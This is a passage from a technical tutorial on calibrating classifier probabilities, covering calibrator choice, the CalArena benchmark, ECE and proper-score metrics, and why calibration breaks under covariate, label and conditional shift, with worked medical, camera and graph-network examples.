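Regularisation, which penalises large departures from a simpler calibrator, makes matrix scaling much less likely to overfit. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports that unregularised matrix scaling overfits and gives worse test results on almost half of its datasets. The paper's regularised version adjusts the penalties to the number of classes and the size of the calibration set, and performs well on both small and large problems.

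Calibrators that adjust only the top confidence carry less risk, even when the function they fit is quite flexible. Using 5,000 ImageNet photos for calibration, Hekler and colleagues found that splines and an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression beat both temperature methods on every network they tested. Gupta and colleagues compared their spline with temperature scaling on 13 combinations of network and dataset, using 5,000 to 25,000 calibration images. The spline had lower calibration error in 9 of them, and its error was less than 0.3 percentage points higher in the other 4. These results are for in-distribution data, and a flexible calibrator's advantage may not hold under distribution shift.

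With only a few hundred examples, a calibrator that estimates accuracy separately in each bin mostly fits noise. If a bin's true accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 200 examples has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 20 examples the standard error is about 10 points, which is larger than the miscalibration of many networks. Temperature scaling avoids this problem by using every example to estimate a single temperature.

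### The CalArena benchmark

Most comparisons of calibrators cover a few datasets, and their results often conflict. CalArena, which came out in May 2026, is much larger, with nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one trained model with one dataset. Berta and colleagues fit each calibrator on the model's validation predictions and score it on its test predictions. Their main measure is how much the calibrator improves the Brier score, which also penalises loss of predictive power. They rank methods by win rate, the share of competing methods a calibrator beats, and include the uncalibrated model as a competitor.

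Three closely related methods had the best average win rates on two-class problems: quadratic scaling (Platt scaling with an added squared term), Platt scaling on logits, and beta calibration, which gives $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ separate slopes. Spline calibration came fourth. How much calibration helps depends heavily on the model. For classical models on tabular data, such as random forests, the best calibrators had win rates of about 0.6 and the uncalibrated model about 0.5, so calibration hardly mattered. On image tasks, the uncalibrated model's win rate was below 0.2.

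For problems with more classes, structured matrix scaling ranks first on average, followed by its vector version, plain vector scaling and splines. Plain matrix scaling does little better than temperature scaling despite its many extra parameters. On ImageNet, where matrix methods were too slow to run, ensemble temperature scaling performed best in almost every comparison.

The next table gives average changes in percentage points for the image benchmarks with more than two classes, since win rates don't show how large the differences are. The ECE here covers only the top class.

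| Calibrator | ECE reduction, 20 smaller tasks | Accuracy change | ECE reduction, 8 ImageNet models | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 8.6 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 8.6 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Vector scaling | 8.5 | +0.6 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Structured matrix scaling | 8.9 | +0.8 | not run | not run |
| Matrix scaling | −4.5 | −4.5 | not run | not run |
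| Isotonic, one-versus-rest | 7.3 | +0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Histogram with equal-sized bins, one-versus-rest | 6.7 | −10.9 | 2.8 | −73.7 |

Temperature scaling gets nearly all of the available improvement when only the confidence needs to be calibrated. The benchmark's main ranking is based on the accuracy of all the class probabilities, and Berta and colleagues acknowledge that methods could rank differently on the top class alone.

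In the last row, the calibrator improves the classifier's ECE but badly damages the classifier. The number of classes probably explains the collapse. With ten equal-sized bins, the top bin for "goldfish" holds the 10% of images with the highest goldfish scores. Only about 0.1% of ImageNet photos show goldfish, so at most 1% of that bin can be goldfish, and the calibrated probability is 1% or less. On average, a photo lands in the top bin for 100 classes, so the calibrated probabilities can no longer separate the correct class from the others.

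CalArena doesn't appear to test distribution shift. Berta and colleagues describe no shifted test sets, and the image predictions come from standard benchmarks whose validation and test images are alike. The ranking is therefore good evidence of how well a calibrator will do on the in-distribution test set, but not of how well it will do under shift. Most of the experiments use tabular data, only 41 use images, and none uses text.

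### A default choice and the checks before freezing

With more than two classes, temperature scaling is the best default. It works with a few hundred examples, can't lower accuracy, and allows comparison with most published results. With two classes, Platt scaling on logits is a good default if the calibration set has at least a few hundred examples of the rarer class. In the worked split above, the hospital has 200 calibration patients with pneumonia, which is about the minimum, so it should also fit temperature scaling.

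A team can compare a more flexible calibrator with a simpler one by cross-validation within the calibration set. It fits each calibrator on four fifths of the examples, computes the log loss on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. To be chosen, the more flexible calibrator should have a lower log loss by clearly more than the variation between folds. The team then refits the chosen calibrator on the whole calibration set.

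A few quick checks catch most mistakes:

- Compare the log loss on the calibration set before and after fitting. Temperature scaling can't make it worse if the search includes $T = 1$, so an increase means a bug.
- Compare the predicted classes before and after. With temperature scaling they must be identical. With other calibrators, count the changes and recompute accuracy.
- Look at the size of $T$. A value at the edge of the search range often means that labels and logits are out of order, or that the classifier got every calibration example right, in which case the log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0. A value far below 1 can mean that someone passed probabilities to the softmax instead of logits.
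- Check the direction. $T$ should normally be above 1 if average confidence exceeds accuracy on the calibration set, and below 1 if the classifier is underconfident.
- Refit on a few hundred random resamples of the calibration set, drawing whole patients or other groups. If $T$ varies between 1.4 and 1.6, the set is large enough for most purposes. If it varies between 0.9 and 2.1, the data don't even settle whether confidence should go up or down.
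- Search the outputs of isotonic regression and histogram binning for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and set a floor and a ceiling to replace them.

The team saves the calibrator's fitted parameters with the classifier's version, the preprocessing code and the list of calibration examples before anyone computes results on the shifted test sets.

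## Measuring calibration on the shifted data

With the calibrator frozen, the team runs the classifier on every test set and compares its probabilities with the labels. Most papers summarise that comparison with the ECE, which is easy to understand but should be reported with a few other metrics. On a small shifted test set, the ECE can be several points too high. It can also be close to zero when the classifier's confidence no longer helps distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

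### Sampling noise in the ECE

Take a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are all close to 0.8, and a test set of 300 examples in 15 bins of 20. By chance, some bins will have an accuracy of 0.70 and others 0.90. The ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. The accuracy in a bin of 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore about

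$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.07.$$

With 10,000 test examples, each bin holds 667 and the same formula gives 0.012. The true calibration error is zero in both cases.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias on simulated predictions that imitate real networks. They found that it is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the ECE is least reliable for comparing good calibrators. For each of ten real networks, they chose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, first using the ECE and then using their best estimate of the true error. The two choices matched for only three networks. In another simulation, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of 2 points, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only miscalibration above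 10 points. They used a squared form of the error, so these figures are only a rough guide for the ordinary ECE.

The bias also differs between the test sets being compared. Shifted test sets are often smaller than the in-distribution one. Even at equal size, their ECE tends to be noisier because more predictions have middling confidence, where chance gaps are larger. With 100 examples in a bin, the expected gap of a perfectly calibrated classifier is about 1 percentage point at confidence 0.98 and almost 4 points at 0.7. Some of the rise in ECE under shift can therefore be noise.

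Even a perfectly calibrated classifier usually gets an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero on a finite test set, and a simulation can estimate how far above. The simulation keeps the confidences from the test set, marks each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. The average over a thousand repeats estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would get. If the measured ECE is 0.031 and the simulated average is 0.028, the test has found very little miscalibration.

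Another option is to subtract the expected noise, which is easiest with squared gaps. In a bin with $n_b$ examples and accuracy $a$, noise adds about $a(1-a)/(n_b-1)$ to the squared gap. Roelofs and colleagues found that a debiased estimator of this kind was clearly better than the standard ECE. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared error from a debiased estimate. Bootstrapping the ordinary ECE works less well, because resampling adds more noise to an estimate that is already too high because of noise.

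### Bins and classes

Wide bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have a confidence of 0.94 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.96 and are always right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 4 points in each half. But with 15 equal-width bins, all the predictions fall into the top bin (0.933 to 1), where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0.

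Networks often place many of their predictions in that bin. On the 25-category ImageNet task, Su and colleagues found that 80% of predictions on familiar subtypes fell in it, as did 50% of predictions on new subtypes. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, divide this crowded region more finely. Roelofs and colleagues found them consistently less biased than equal-width bins.

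The choice of binning scheme matters most when the miscalibration is small. Su and colleagues found that ECE rose by 5 to 28 points on new subtypes, and recomputing their results with equal-mass bins changed those rises by at most 0.7 points.

Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of examples in the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises their upper bound on the bias. A reasonable default is 15 equal-mass bins, or fewer if that would leave under about 100 examples in each. The team should choose the number before looking at the shifted results and use it for every calibrator.

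The usual ECE also ignores every class except the predicted one. Suppose a classifier gives many scans the probabilities 0.7 for benign, 0.2 for infection and 0.1 for cancer. If 70% are benign and the other 30% are cancer, the ECE is 0, although cancer is three times as common as predicted. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, point out that a small probability of an aggressive cancer can be enough reason to act. They prove that the ECE and several related measures can be zero for a model whose full set of probabilities is far from calibrated.

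If people will act on the probability of one class, the team should bin the predictions by that probability and compare it with how often the class occurs in each bin. Even with two classes, binning by confidence puts "sick, 90%" and "healthy, 90%" together, so underconfidence in one can cancel overconfidence in the other.

### The direction of the error and the lost accuracy

The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident overall, which the ECE does not. It has no upward bias, because chance errors in different bins cancel. With 1,500 test examples, its standard error is only about 1 point. If the ECE is about equal to the size of the signed gap, the classifier errs in the same direction at nearly all confidence levels.

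Under a severe shift, the ECE is often close to confidence minus accuracy. Su and colleagues found this on new subtypes for all 22 combinations of network and dataset they tested. The rise in ECE was therefore roughly the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence, so a large part of it was just lost accuracy.

That makes it risky to compare ECEs across datasets. The same type of network, ResNet-50, had these results on two of the datasets:

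| New subtypes of | Drop in accuracy | Drop in confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man-made objects | 38.6 points | 16.2 points | 22.1 points |
| Plants and animals | 12.6 points | 3.6 points | 9.0 points |

The ECE rose much less on the new plants and animals than on the man-made objects because the network lost less accuracy on them. Its confidence adjusted less well to the loss, falling by only 29% as much as its accuracy, against 42% for the man-made objects. Reporting accuracy and mean confidence next to the ECE shows this. Differences in accuracy are less of a problem when comparing calibrators that keep the predicted class, since they all have the same accuracy on a given test set.

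### Constant predictions and proper scores

A classifier can get a very low ECE by giving every prediction the same confidence. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this with an image network on ImageNet. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 calibration photos, used that accuracy as the confidence for all 40,000 test photos, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

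| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| The same for every photo | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence had by far the lowest ECE, though it is the same for doubtful and easy photos. Always predicting the base rate can give a lower ECE than stating the true probabilities, because the true probabilities spread over many bins, each with its own sampling noise. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) argues that the problem affects all earlier calibration measures, not only the ECE.

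Giving every input the same confidence usually stops producing a low ECE under shift, because that confidence can't fall when accuracy does. If it matched accuracy before the shift, the ECE afterwards equals the drop in accuracy. However, a calibrator that maps many different scores to the same confidence can still get some of this undeserved reduction in ECE.

The last two columns of the table expose the constant. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scores, meaning that a model gets the best expected value by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

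$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the classifier assigns to class $k$ for example $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some papers divide the score by the number of classes. With two classes, many papers use only one of the two equal terms, which halves the score. Scores from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same version.

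To see why the score is proper, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the model predicts $q$. With one term, the expected score is

$$0.8(1-q)^2 + 0.2q^2 = (q - 0.8)^2 + 0.16.$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.8$. The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The 0.16 remains even for a perfect forecast, because the event is uncertain.

The same split works for a whole test set. Let $c$ be the confidence and $a(c)$ the accuracy of predictions made at that confidence. Scoring the confidence against whether each prediction was right gives

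$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - a(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)(1 - a(c))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Refinement error is low when the model separates predictions that are nearly always right from those that are often wrong. The earlier example had 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 51 were right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 20 were right. Here are three ways to state the confidence for those 100 predictions:

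| Stated confidence | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (original) | 0.07 | 0.0055 | 0.1765 | 0.1820 |
| 0.85 and 0.50 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.1765 | 0.1765 |
| 0.71 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.2059 |

The ECE can't distinguish the last two rows, but the Brier score can.

Log loss has a similar split, but it is more sensitive to errors in very small probabilities. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model predicts 1 in 100,000. The expected Brier score gets worse by about 0.1%, while the expected log loss rises by nearly half. Log loss is therefore better at catching errors about rare events, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Afrin and Shihab avoid infinite losses by setting a floor of one in a million for the probabilities in advance, which limits the loss from a single mistake to 13.8.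 The floor belongs in the report because a different floor would change the loss from the same mistake.

### The before-and-after difference

Refinement error makes up most of the Brier score in the example, and this is typical. A higher Brier score on shifted data may only mean that the data are harder. Comparing the score before and after calibration on the same test set removes most of this problem. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues call this difference Post-Hoc Improvement:

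$$\Phi(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(g(f(x_i)), y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the calibrator and $\ell$ is a proper score, usually the Brier score. A positive value means the calibrator helped. In the example, recalibrating gives +0.0055 and the constant gives −0.0239.

The argument for this measure is that a calibrator can't reduce refinement error, as explained in the previous section, so if the expected score improves, calibration error must have fallen by at least as much. If the calibrator never maps two different outputs to the same one, as with temperature scaling, refinement error stays the same and the improvement equals the fall in calibration error. The argument doesn't require the test data to resemble the calibration data, so it also holds under shift.

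The difference is more stable on small test sets because computing it doesn't require estimating accuracy in bins. Gruber and Buettner estimated the effect of three calibrators using test sets of different sizes. Depending on the size, the common calibration measures could substantially overestimate or underestimate the improvement. Of the measures they compared, only the square root of the Brier score gave a stable estimate at every size.

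In 832 two-class tabular experiments, histogram binning with equal-sized bins had the largest average reduction in ECE of 20 entries, but the worst average change in Brier score. It also lowered the ECE of CalArena's image classifiers while making them worse.

The main drawback of Post-Hoc Improvement is that its values are hard to interpret. Correcting an overconfidence of 10 percentage points on every prediction improves the one-term Brier score by only 0.01. Post-Hoc Improvement also doesn't measure how much miscalibration is left, so a calibrator can help and still leave the classifier badly overconfident. The ECE and the signed gap remain useful for measuring the miscalibration that is left.

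### Ranking right and wrong predictions

When only the order of the confidences matters, the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If the correct predictions have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.70 and 0.50, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random confidences would give about 0.5. Medical papers often use AUROC to measure how well a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones, rather than how well its confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

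A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the cases a classifier answers (risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage), starting with its most confident cases. A better confidence ranking lowers the area under this curve, but lower overall accuracy raises it. On new subtypes in the 25-category task, the area for Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 rose from 0.011 to 0.196. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.78, so the area rose partly because the ranking got worse, not only because accuracy fell.

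Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidences keeps the predictions in the same order, so it can't change either measure. The same prediction in each pair still has the higher confidence, and the classifier answers the same cases at each level of coverage. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 can still select a different number of cases after the transformation.

Su and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling can't repair the damaged ranking. This is strictly true only with two classes, but as the previous section showed, the order usually changes little with more classes. A large change in AUROC after temperature scaling is more likely to come from a bug or a rounding problem. Afrin and Shihab note that very high scores can round to the same number, which creates ties that aren't in the original scores.

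### The report to produce

For each test set, the report should give the number of examples and the accuracy, along with the mean confidence, ECE, Brier score, log loss and AUROC with and without the calibrator. Each shift needs its own row, because an average over shifts can hide harm on one of them. The most important column is the improvement in a proper score, which the team calculates by comparing the scores with and without the calibrator on each example.

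This shortened version uses invented numbers for the hospital's pneumonia classifier, which is underconfident before calibration. Arrows show the change from uncalibrated to calibrated, and the Brier score uses one term.

| Test set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) | Brier improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, old scanner | 94.0% | 90.0% → 94.1% | 4.2 → 1.1 | +0.0022 (0.0012 to 0.0032) |
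| Hospital A, new scanner | 91.0% | 88.4% → 92.3% | 3.3 → 2.4 | +0.0006 (−0.0010 to 0.0022) |
| Hospital B | 84.0% | 86.1% → 90.2% | 3.4 → 6.6 | −0.0040 (−0.0058 to −0.0022) |
| Hospital B, oracle calibrator | 84.0% | 86.1% → 84.2% | 3.4 → 2.6 | +0.0010 (0.0000 to 0.0020) |

The calibrator improves calibration on familiar data, has no clear effect on data from the new scanner and worsens calibration at hospital B. The oracle row shows that the same type of calibrator could have helped slightly at hospital B if the team had had labels from there to fit it. An oracle also shows whether one setting could work for both distributions. In Su and colleagues' experiments, an oracle temperature reduced the ECE on new subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it to about 10 on familiar ones.

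A report covering many shifts should include the share on which calibration made the proper score worse. Afrin and Shihab fitted calibrators for language-model graders on one task and tested them on another, in 448 combinations. Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.052 on average but made it worse in 34% of cases. Part of any such share is noise, since a calibrator with only tiny random effects would appear to worsen the score about half the time. It therefore helps to count separately the shifts where the whole interval for the improvement lies below zero.

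To get an interval for one test set, the team resamples the patients with replacement a few thousand times and recalculates the average improvement each time. The corrupted test set in the worked split has 45,000 images but only 3,000 patients, so treating the images as independent could make the interval almost four times too narrow.

Results that share a model or a dataset aren't independent either. Afrin and Shihab resample whole graders and whole tasks because their 448 combinations come from only eight of each. Berta and colleagues resample whole datasets when they have enough. With only two or three models or datasets, resampling them gives little information, and it is better to report every result separately.

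## Why a calibrator can fail when the data change

Fitting a calibrator amounts to estimating how often predictions with a given score are correct in the calibration set. This rate depends on the data as well as the classifier, so it can change when the data change, even if the classifier and calibrator stay fixed.

### Covariate shift

Suppose a classifier names the animals in wildlife-camera photos, and take all the photos that get a calibrated confidence of 0.80. Some are easy daytime photos, on which the classifier is right 90% of the time. The others are hard night photos, on which it is right 50% of the time. In the calibration set, 75% of these photos are easy, so the overall rate is

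$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.80.$$

The team then installs cameras in a forest where most animals come out at night. Now only 25% of the photos with this score are easy, and the rate is

$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.60.$$

The calibrator was correct for the old mix of photos, but the mix has changed. As a result, the classifier is overconfident by 20 points at this score, although each photo's label probabilities are unchanged.

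This could happen because the classifier gave the same score to photos that differ in difficulty. If it had given 0.90 to the easy photos and 0.50 to the hard ones, changing their proportions wouldn't have affected its calibration. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, note that a model that has learned the true probability of each label given the input would be calibrated before and after a covariate shift.

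They also simulated an imperfect model by training a small network on a two-class problem, calibrating it with isotonic regression, and then changing the distribution of the inputs. Among predictions between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive in the original data, but nearly 100% were positive in the shifted data. So covariate shift can also make a calibrated model underconfident. On the shifted data, the calibrated model could be further from perfect calibration than the uncalibrated one.

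### Label shift

Under label shift, even a classifier that has learned the exact probabilities loses its calibration. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is sick equal the odds for the whole population multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the patient's scan. Label shift changes the population odds and leaves the strength of the evidence alone. If the share of positives goes from $b$ to $b'$, a calibrated probability $p$ should therefore become $p'$, where

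$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Suppose the share of positives rises from 20% to 35%. The population odds rise from 0.25 to 0.54, so all odds grow by a factor of 2.15. A probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 2.15, and the new probability is 2.15/3.15 = 0.68. Similarly, 0.10 becomes 0.19 and 0.90 becomes 0.95.

The old probabilities of sickness are now too low for every patient, so the classifier is underconfident when it predicts "sick" and overconfident when it predicts "healthy". A prediction of "sick" at 90% confidence is right 95% of the time, while a prediction of "healthy" at 90% is right only 81% of the time.

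Multiplying the odds by 2.15 adds 0.77 to the logit of "sick". Temperature scaling can only stretch or shrink logits, so no temperature makes this correction, even one fitted on the new data. Platt scaling includes an offset that could make the correction, but an offset fitted on the old data matches the old class frequencies.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates the problem with simulated data for which the best possible classifier can be computed. That classifier is perfectly calibrated when the classes are equally common. When one class rises to 80% of the data, its odds grow by a factor of 4, so a prediction of 0.50 should be 0.80. The paper also proves that this correction to the odds works for imperfect classifiers when applied to the share of positives in each bin of scores, because if the distribution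 of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of scores.

Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that developers often create label shift on purpose by training medical models on a more even mix of classes than occurs in use. If a model is calibrated on data in which half the patients are sick, but only 5% of patients in the clinic are sick, then a predicted 0.90 probability of sickness should be 0.32 in the clinic.

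The odds formula can be wrong even when the new share of positives is known exactly. Suppose 20% of cases were positive in the old data, and the calibrated scores are all either 0.10 or 0.60. In the new data, 27.5% of cases get the higher score and 35% are positive. The odds formula changes the two scores to 0.19 and 0.76, while multiplying both by 1.47 gives 0.15 and 0.88. The corrected scores average 35% under both methods, but they differ by 12 points for the riskier cases. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies this problem for loan defaults, where lenders often have an estimate of the future default rate but no labels. Which correction to use depends on the kind of shift one assumes.

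### Conditional shift

Suppose a certain faint shadow on an X-ray means pneumonia in 30% of vaccinated patients and 70% of unvaccinated ones. With equal numbers of each, the shadow means pneumonia half the time. If 80% of the patients with this shadow are vaccinated, the probability falls to

$$0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70 = 0.38.$$

The X-ray doesn't show who is vaccinated, so the probability of pneumonia given the image has changed, which is a conditional shift. If the classifier also received each patient's vaccination status, the same change would be a covariate shift. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) also name missing variables as a cause of conditional shift, and say it is especially common in tabular data.

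The same reasoning explains why a calibrator fails so easily. Its only input is the classifier's score, so it can't account for whether a photo was taken at night, even when the classifier can detect this from the image. A covariate shift for the classifier, such as an increase in night photos, can therefore change the probability of a label given the score, which makes it a conditional shift for the calibrator.

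No general formula corrects a conditional shift, because the new label probabilities could be anything. Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can also make the scores worse. Afrin and Shihab tested a label-shift correction that estimates the new class frequencies from unlabelled scores. It improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 under an artificial, pure label shift. When they moved calibrators between real language tasks, Platt scaling alone improved on the raw scores, but Platt scaling with this correction gave scores that were worse than the raw ones in 49% of cases, and worse by 0.023 on average.

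### When a calibrator does transfer

A well-fitted calibrator remains reliable on new data if, at every score that occurs there, predictions are right as often as they were in the data used to fit it. The frequency of each score can change, so the classifier can become less accurate without losing calibration, provided that its scores fall accordingly.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, prove a version of this for two-class problems with several sources of data. One function of the score can calibrate a classifier on all the sources only if each score corresponds to the same probability of the positive class in every source. They give the example of patients with a score of 0.9, of whom 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. Any single prediction for these patients will be wrong by at least 5 percentage points in one of the hospitals.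 A calibrator fitted on the pooled data might output 0.90 for them and appear perfectly calibrated on a pooled test set. A classifier that is calibrated in every hospital is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients.

Under covariate shift, one can write down exactly how much the rate changes. For each input $x$, let $a(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's prediction is right, and let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, which is how many times more common $x$ is in the new data than in the old. Among inputs with score $s$, the new rate is the old average of $a$ weighted by $w$:

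$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,a \mid s]}{\mathbb{E}[w \mid s]} = r_{\text{old}}(s) + \frac{\text{Cov}(w, a \mid s)}{\mathbb{E}[w \mid s]}$$

In the camera example, easy photos became a third as common and hard ones three times as common. The average of $w$ is 1 and the covariance is −0.20, so the rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

The calibrator transfers when the covariance is zero. This happens if all inputs with the same score are equally likely to be classified correctly, or if the shift favours neither the easier nor the harder inputs at each score. For example, if the new forest had more deer and fewer foxes, and a score of 0.80 was equally reliable for both, the calibrator would still work.

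Multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration, builds on this idea by requiring a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, or under many different weightings of the data. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier result showing that if these weightings include $w$, the model remains calibrated after the covariate shift. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), a good approximation of $w$ is enough for an approximate guarantee.

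Before looking at any shifted data, the team can split the in-distribution test set into groups whose frequency might change, such as day and night or old and young patients, and measure the calibration of each. In the camera example, this would reveal the rates of 90% and 50% behind the 0.80. This check can't detect miscalibration in groups that nobody recorded or that are missing from the old data.

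### Why temperature scaling can help one model and harm another

With two classes, the confidence at temperature $T$ is $\sigma(\text{margin}/T)$, where the margin is the larger logit minus the smaller one. For simplicity, suppose all of a model's predictions on a dataset have the same margin.

The first model in the table is overconfident on familiar data. Its margin of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95, but its accuracy is 0.85, so the fitted temperature is 1.73. The second model is underconfident. Its margin of 1.5 gives a confidence of 0.82, but its accuracy is 0.90, so the fitted temperature is 0.68. For both models, the shift lowers the margin by a fifth and lowers accuracy by more than it lowers raw confidence.

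| Model and data | Margin | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Calibrated confidence | Raw gap | Calibrated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, familiar | 3.0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Overconfident, shifted | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Underconfident, familiar | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Underconfident, shifted | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

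The shift pushes both models toward overconfidence. Calibration helps the first model because its temperature lowers confidence, though not enough for the shifted data, which would need a temperature of 5.9. Calibration harms the second model because its temperature raises confidence. Without calibration, the second model's initial underconfidence would have nearly cancelled the effect of the shift. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of cancellation in newer image models.

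In this example, calibration does harm whenever accuracy on the shifted data is closer to the raw confidence than to the calibrated confidence. The halfway point between the two confidences is 0.81 for the second model, so calibration harms it if accuracy falls below 81%. For the first model the halfway point is 0.86, and calibration would harm it only if accuracy rose above 86%, which is higher than on familiar data. A fitted temperature below 1, which raises confidence, is therefore a reason to be careful when the new data are likely to be harder.

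A calibrator can also have almost no effect on shifted data. When Lehmann and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on clean satellite images to moderately cloudy ones, the ECE of one group of models was 0.403, compared with 0.400 without temperature scaling.

### A worked-out mechanism for graph networks

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) calculates how far a shift moves the best temperature in one simple model. It studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, by averaging information from each node's neighbours.

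The model has two equally common classes. The logits of one class follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and those of the other have mean $-m$ and the same variance. Dividing one normal density by the other shows that, at a positive logit $t$, the odds of a correct prediction are $e^{2mt/s^2}$. So

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(t), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

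The model is calibrated if $\kappa = 1$ and overconfident if $\kappa < 1$, and the best temperature is $1/\kappa$. This part of the argument doesn't depend on graphs. For example, logits with mean 2 and variance 4 give $\kappa = 1$ and an accuracy of 84%. If noise in the inputs doubles the variance, $\kappa$ falls to 0.5. Accuracy drops to 76%, but mean confidence rises from 84% to 86% because the noise also pushes many logits further from zero. A temperature of 2 would restore calibration exactly.

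(Bahi calls added noise a covariate shift but, like thick cloud on satellite images, it is at least partly a conditional shift.)

For graphs, $m$ and $s^2$ depend on the homophily $h$, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class. If a network is calibrated on a graph with homophily $h$ and then used on one with homophily $h'$,

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h'-1)\,\bigl(1+4h(1-h)\rho\bigr)}{(2h-1)\,\bigl(1+4h'(1-h')\rho\bigr)},$$

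where $\rho$ measures how clearly a node's own features separate the classes. With $\rho = 1$ and a fall in homophily from 0.8 to 0.7, $\kappa$ is 0.59 and the best temperature is 1.68. A prediction with a logit of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and is right 77% of the time. If homophily rises to 0.9 instead, the same prediction is right 96% of the time, so the network has become underconfident.

The derivation is correct for this model, but the model is narrow because it assumes a linear classifier and nodes with many neighbours. It also assumes that the number of neighbours stays the same, because $\kappa$ is proportional to that number. In simulations, the predicted temperatures correlated at 0.99 with the best ones, but the simulated graphs came from the same kind of model as the formula.

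The results on real data are more mixed. Bahi added noise to five graphs, and a single oracle temperature brought the ECE down to 0.024 or less on all of them, so one temperature was flexible enough. The temperature fitted on the original data did worse than the oracle on four of the graphs. Compared with the uncalibrated network, it still lowered the ECE on four of the five, but raised it from 0.145 to 0.206 on the fifth.

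### What a drop in accuracy can reveal

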